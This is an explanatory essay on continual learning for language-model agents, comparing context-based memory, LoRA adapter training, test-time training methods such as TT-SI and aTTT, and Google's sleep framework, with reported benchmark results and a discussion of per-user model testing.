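A toy model with two weights shows how learning a new task can undo an old one. The model's answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the model has learned this with w₁ = w₂ = 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on task B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the answer to task B. The model now gets task B right but answers 4 in task A. Other weights would solve both tasks (w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1), but reaching them requires changing w₂, which training on task B alone does not do.

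Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, attribute forgetting to limited capacity, which forces a network to overwrite old knowledge. The toy model forgets even though it has enough capacity, because its later training includes no examples of the old task. Mixing in such examples, known as replay, is a common remedy, but it requires storing them.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. Continual backprop regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units, which keeps the network able to learn. That would not be enough to establish his claim, because a network that can learn new skills may still forget old ones.

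Most experiments on agents leave the original weights unchanged and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights called an adapter. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids with 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but also removes what the agent has learned. While the adapter is active, it can make the model worse at other tasks.

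### The same experience in context and in weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two approaches. Besides keeping past attempts in the context window of Qwen3.5-9B, as the first section described, they gave the same model an adapter and trained it on its own attempts with GRPO, the algorithm that ORBIT also uses. The adapter stayed in place for the whole series of tasks. Success rates were:

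| What changes | Code repository | Office apps | Science simulation | Database repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone did much better on average than training alone, even though it could hold only part of the agent's experience. On the code repository, two versions of the agent kept the best attempt from every round. By the last task, their context windows held attempts from an average of three and six of the 21 earlier tasks. They still succeeded 36% and 39% of the time, compared with 22% for the agent whose training had covered every task. Database repair was the only series where training did about as well as context. It had twice as many tasks as the other series,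 so weight updates may need more experience to work well.

Adding training to the best context method raised the average by 2.2 points. This difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points across the five task orders, so it could be due to chance. But training also helped with each of the other three rules for choosing what to keep, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. The training method matters too. Self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

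Context and training also changed the agent's behaviour in different ways. With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up things it already knew, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In the first attempt with context alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each of the other three and finished without checking. With training as well, it requested the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. It passed all 16 attempts at this task, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the improvement, but the pattern is consistent with context supplying facts about the environment and training correcting bad habits.

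They also removed either the adapter or the stored attempts from agents that had learned in both ways. On the code repository, one agent solved 43.8% of its old tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the stored attempts. In the office apps, the stored attempts alone preserved most of the improvement, and the adapter alone did worse than the original model. These tests used a single task order and tasks the agent had already practised, but they show that some of what an agent learns can remain in its weights after the stored attempts are removed.

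In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking on an adversarial task, where weight updates helped more with later tasks and caused less forgetting than in-context learning did. Their system updates a deployed agent's weights while users keep using it through an ordinary chat interface. The agent gets only one attempt at each situation, so the system stores its attempts and trains on them repeatedly. This result comes from one task and the opposite result from four, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

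### Facts, rules and general skill

The best evidence that weights can hold something notes can't comes from *Continual-ARC*. In it, Lenton and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a stronger one. This made the small model better at unfamiliar types of puzzle, while notes had no measurable effect. They also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, without success. Their experiment shows that training can put a general skill into the weights, but not that an agent can acquire the skill from its own experience.

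*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including some that change the prompt, change the weights or compress the context. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised finance accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trained the weights on new examples while pulling the model's answers towards those of an earlier version of the model.

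That pull is a disadvantage when the old knowledge is wrong. In a second test, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Methods that train the model to imitate an earlier version of itself were slow to replace outdated facts, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning with GRPO adapted best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

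The paper concludes that changing prompts is not enough in most of the situations it tested. This may be too broad. The model was small, and the weight-based methods learned from examples with known answers, which a working agent often lacks. None of the eight methods looks up the current Wikipedia article, which would probably be the easiest way to handle a changed fact. In the test closest to an agent's work, where the results of earlier actions carried over into later steps, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both beat the unchanged model at every length.

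### Training for a single case

Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as temporary updates for the task at hand, so most versions don't produce lasting learning. But they do test whether the same information is more useful in the weights than in the prompt.

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, propose a method called TT-SI, which works as follows:

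1. The model scores the actions it could take. If the gap between its confidence in the best and second-best actions is below 0.95, the harness treats the case as uncertain.
2. The model writes a similar practice case, together with an answer.
3. The harness trains a temporary adapter on this one example.
4. The model answers the original case, and the harness discards the adapter.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy on four tests of calling software functions rose from 54.7% to 60.1%. On one of these tests, the model scored 66.4% unaided, 68.4% with the generated examples in its prompt and 72.4% after training on them, so the same kind of information helped more in the weights than in the prompt.

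But TT-SI does not learn from interaction. The model writes both the practice case and its answer, so it gets no new information about the world. Acikgoz and colleagues think the training brings out knowledge the model already has, and acknowledge that it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. TT-SI also takes a lot of computation for a small gain. On the test above, the harness classified 190 of 294 cases as uncertain and trained a separate adapter for each, including more than half of the cases the model would have got right without training.

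### When an agent trains on its own mistakes

*No Time Like the Present* proposes agentic test-time training (aTTT), which trains on an agent's interactions. After every five steps of an episode, the harness trains an adapter to predict text from that episode, which can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the environment's latest reply, or a summary of progress so far. The updated model then takes the next steps.

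Training an agent on its own recent text creates a risk that notes alone do not. If a household agent keeps opening the same empty drawer, its recent text is full of plans to open the drawer, and training on that text makes it even more likely to do so again. The text used for the next update then contains even more of these plans. In the experiments, the training text from failed episodes became repetitive early and stayed that way, while successful episodes kept producing new text.

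The remedy is to train less on repeated phrases. The method gives each token the weight

w = max(0.05, 1 / (1 + f))

where f is the number of times that a three-token phrase containing it has appeared in earlier updates. If a token belongs to several such phrases, the most frequent one counts. New text has the full weight of 1, a phrase that has appeared three times has a weight of 0.25, and no weight falls below 0.05. If the agent finds a key in the drawer, the new words about the key still count fully, even though the rest of the sentence is familiar.

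On simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 50.7% to 55.7% after it trained on its own reasoning and actions. On software repairs, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7% after training on summaries. The gains were largest for models that could often solve a task but tended to get stuck in long episodes. The paper therefore describes the method as a way to preserve existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

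In a separate comparison using the same summaries, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in the household was 49.3% when the harness put the summaries in the prompt and 54.3% when the model trained on them. Part of this difference comes from the rule about repetition, because training without it reached 52.1%. The agent's original transcript also remained in its context window, so a summary in the prompt may have added little except length.

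Running 140 household tasks took 28.3 minutes with training and 14.6 without it, even though the training ran on separate processors. The harness resets the adapter after each episode, so the agent starts the next one without anything it learned in the last. Keeping the adapter would make the learning last but would also preserve any bad habit the agent had reinforced.

### Google's sleep framework

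Behrouz and colleagues want language models to retain recent knowledge permanently. They compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented their solution to a wider audience in October 2026. The model takes in new information while it is awake. During sleep, it receives little or no new input and reorganises what it has learned.

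The method uses a network whose blocks of weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, while slow blocks hold more stable knowledge. Each update to a fast block could erase something the block had learned earlier, so the model first goes through a consolidation phase:

1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block.
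3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the updated fast block still gives the answers it gave before. The training text comes from the model itself.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

This training does not change the older weights in the slow block, which preserves what they have stored, but the block needs spare capacity for each addition.

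In a second phase, called dreaming, the model practises by writing synthetic training texts about recent material. The system then trains separate copies of the model on the most promising texts. If a copy does better on a test, the model receives a reward for writing the text that copy was trained on. Anthropic's process, also called dreaming, changes only written notes.

One experiment measured how well the model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see:

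| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model to write its own training texts. The full framework adds two or three points to SEAL's results, so most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from an idea already in SEAL. The experiment omits the natural comparison, a model with the passage in its context window.

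Another experiment, on translation, tests forgetting better. Models learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, or from only one of them. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of its gains when it studied both languages in sequence. A model with three levels of consolidation kept nearly all of the performance it had reached when studying each language alone. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one language.

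These results suggest that a network can absorb new material without losing as much of the old. However, the models learned from passages, translation materials and puzzles, not from their own actions in an environment. The process also takes a lot of computation. The model wrote five dreams for each of the 200 passages, and learning to write useful dreams requires training many copies of the model. Sutton and Javed would probably object to the approach because they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to learn from real experience.

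*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It trains the benefits of collected experience into the weights, so the agent no longer needs that experience in its context window.

### A separate model for every user

If agents learn by updating their weights as they work, two users who start with the same model will soon have different ones. Storing and running these models is manageable because users can share the original weights and each needs only a separate adapter. In the aTTT experiments, one system served 16 episodes at once, each with its own adapter, and installed each update in under a tenth of a second.

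Making sure that every model still works is harder. Suppose a company tests each new model on 500 tasks before release. If 10,000 users each have their own model and each model changes once a week, the same standard requires five million test runs a week. An update that teaches an agent one customer's accounting rules might also make it worse at coding or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Changes to a harness need tests too, but a person can read a faulty note and delete it. A faulty change to an adapter is spread over many thousands of numbers, so the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier version and lose everything the agent has learned since.

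Adapters also work only with the model they were trained with. When a better model comes out, the developer has to train new adapters, whereas the new model can usually read the old notes.

A single shared model would avoid some of these problems and could learn from more varied experience. Lenton and colleagues tested this with up to four simulated users, each with different puzzles, and found that training on more users' puzzles made the model better at unfamiliar ones. But with real users, a shared model might reveal one person's private information to someone else, or learn a preference from one company that is wrong for another.

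For now, products mainly keep what agents learn about a particular project outside the weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites the coding tools Cline, Aider and Cursor, whose users write rules for the agent in files and revise them as a project changes. Anthropic's memory tool lets the agent maintain such files itself. TT-SI, aTTT and the sleep framework are still research methods, and their experiments used models far smaller than the best available in late 2026.
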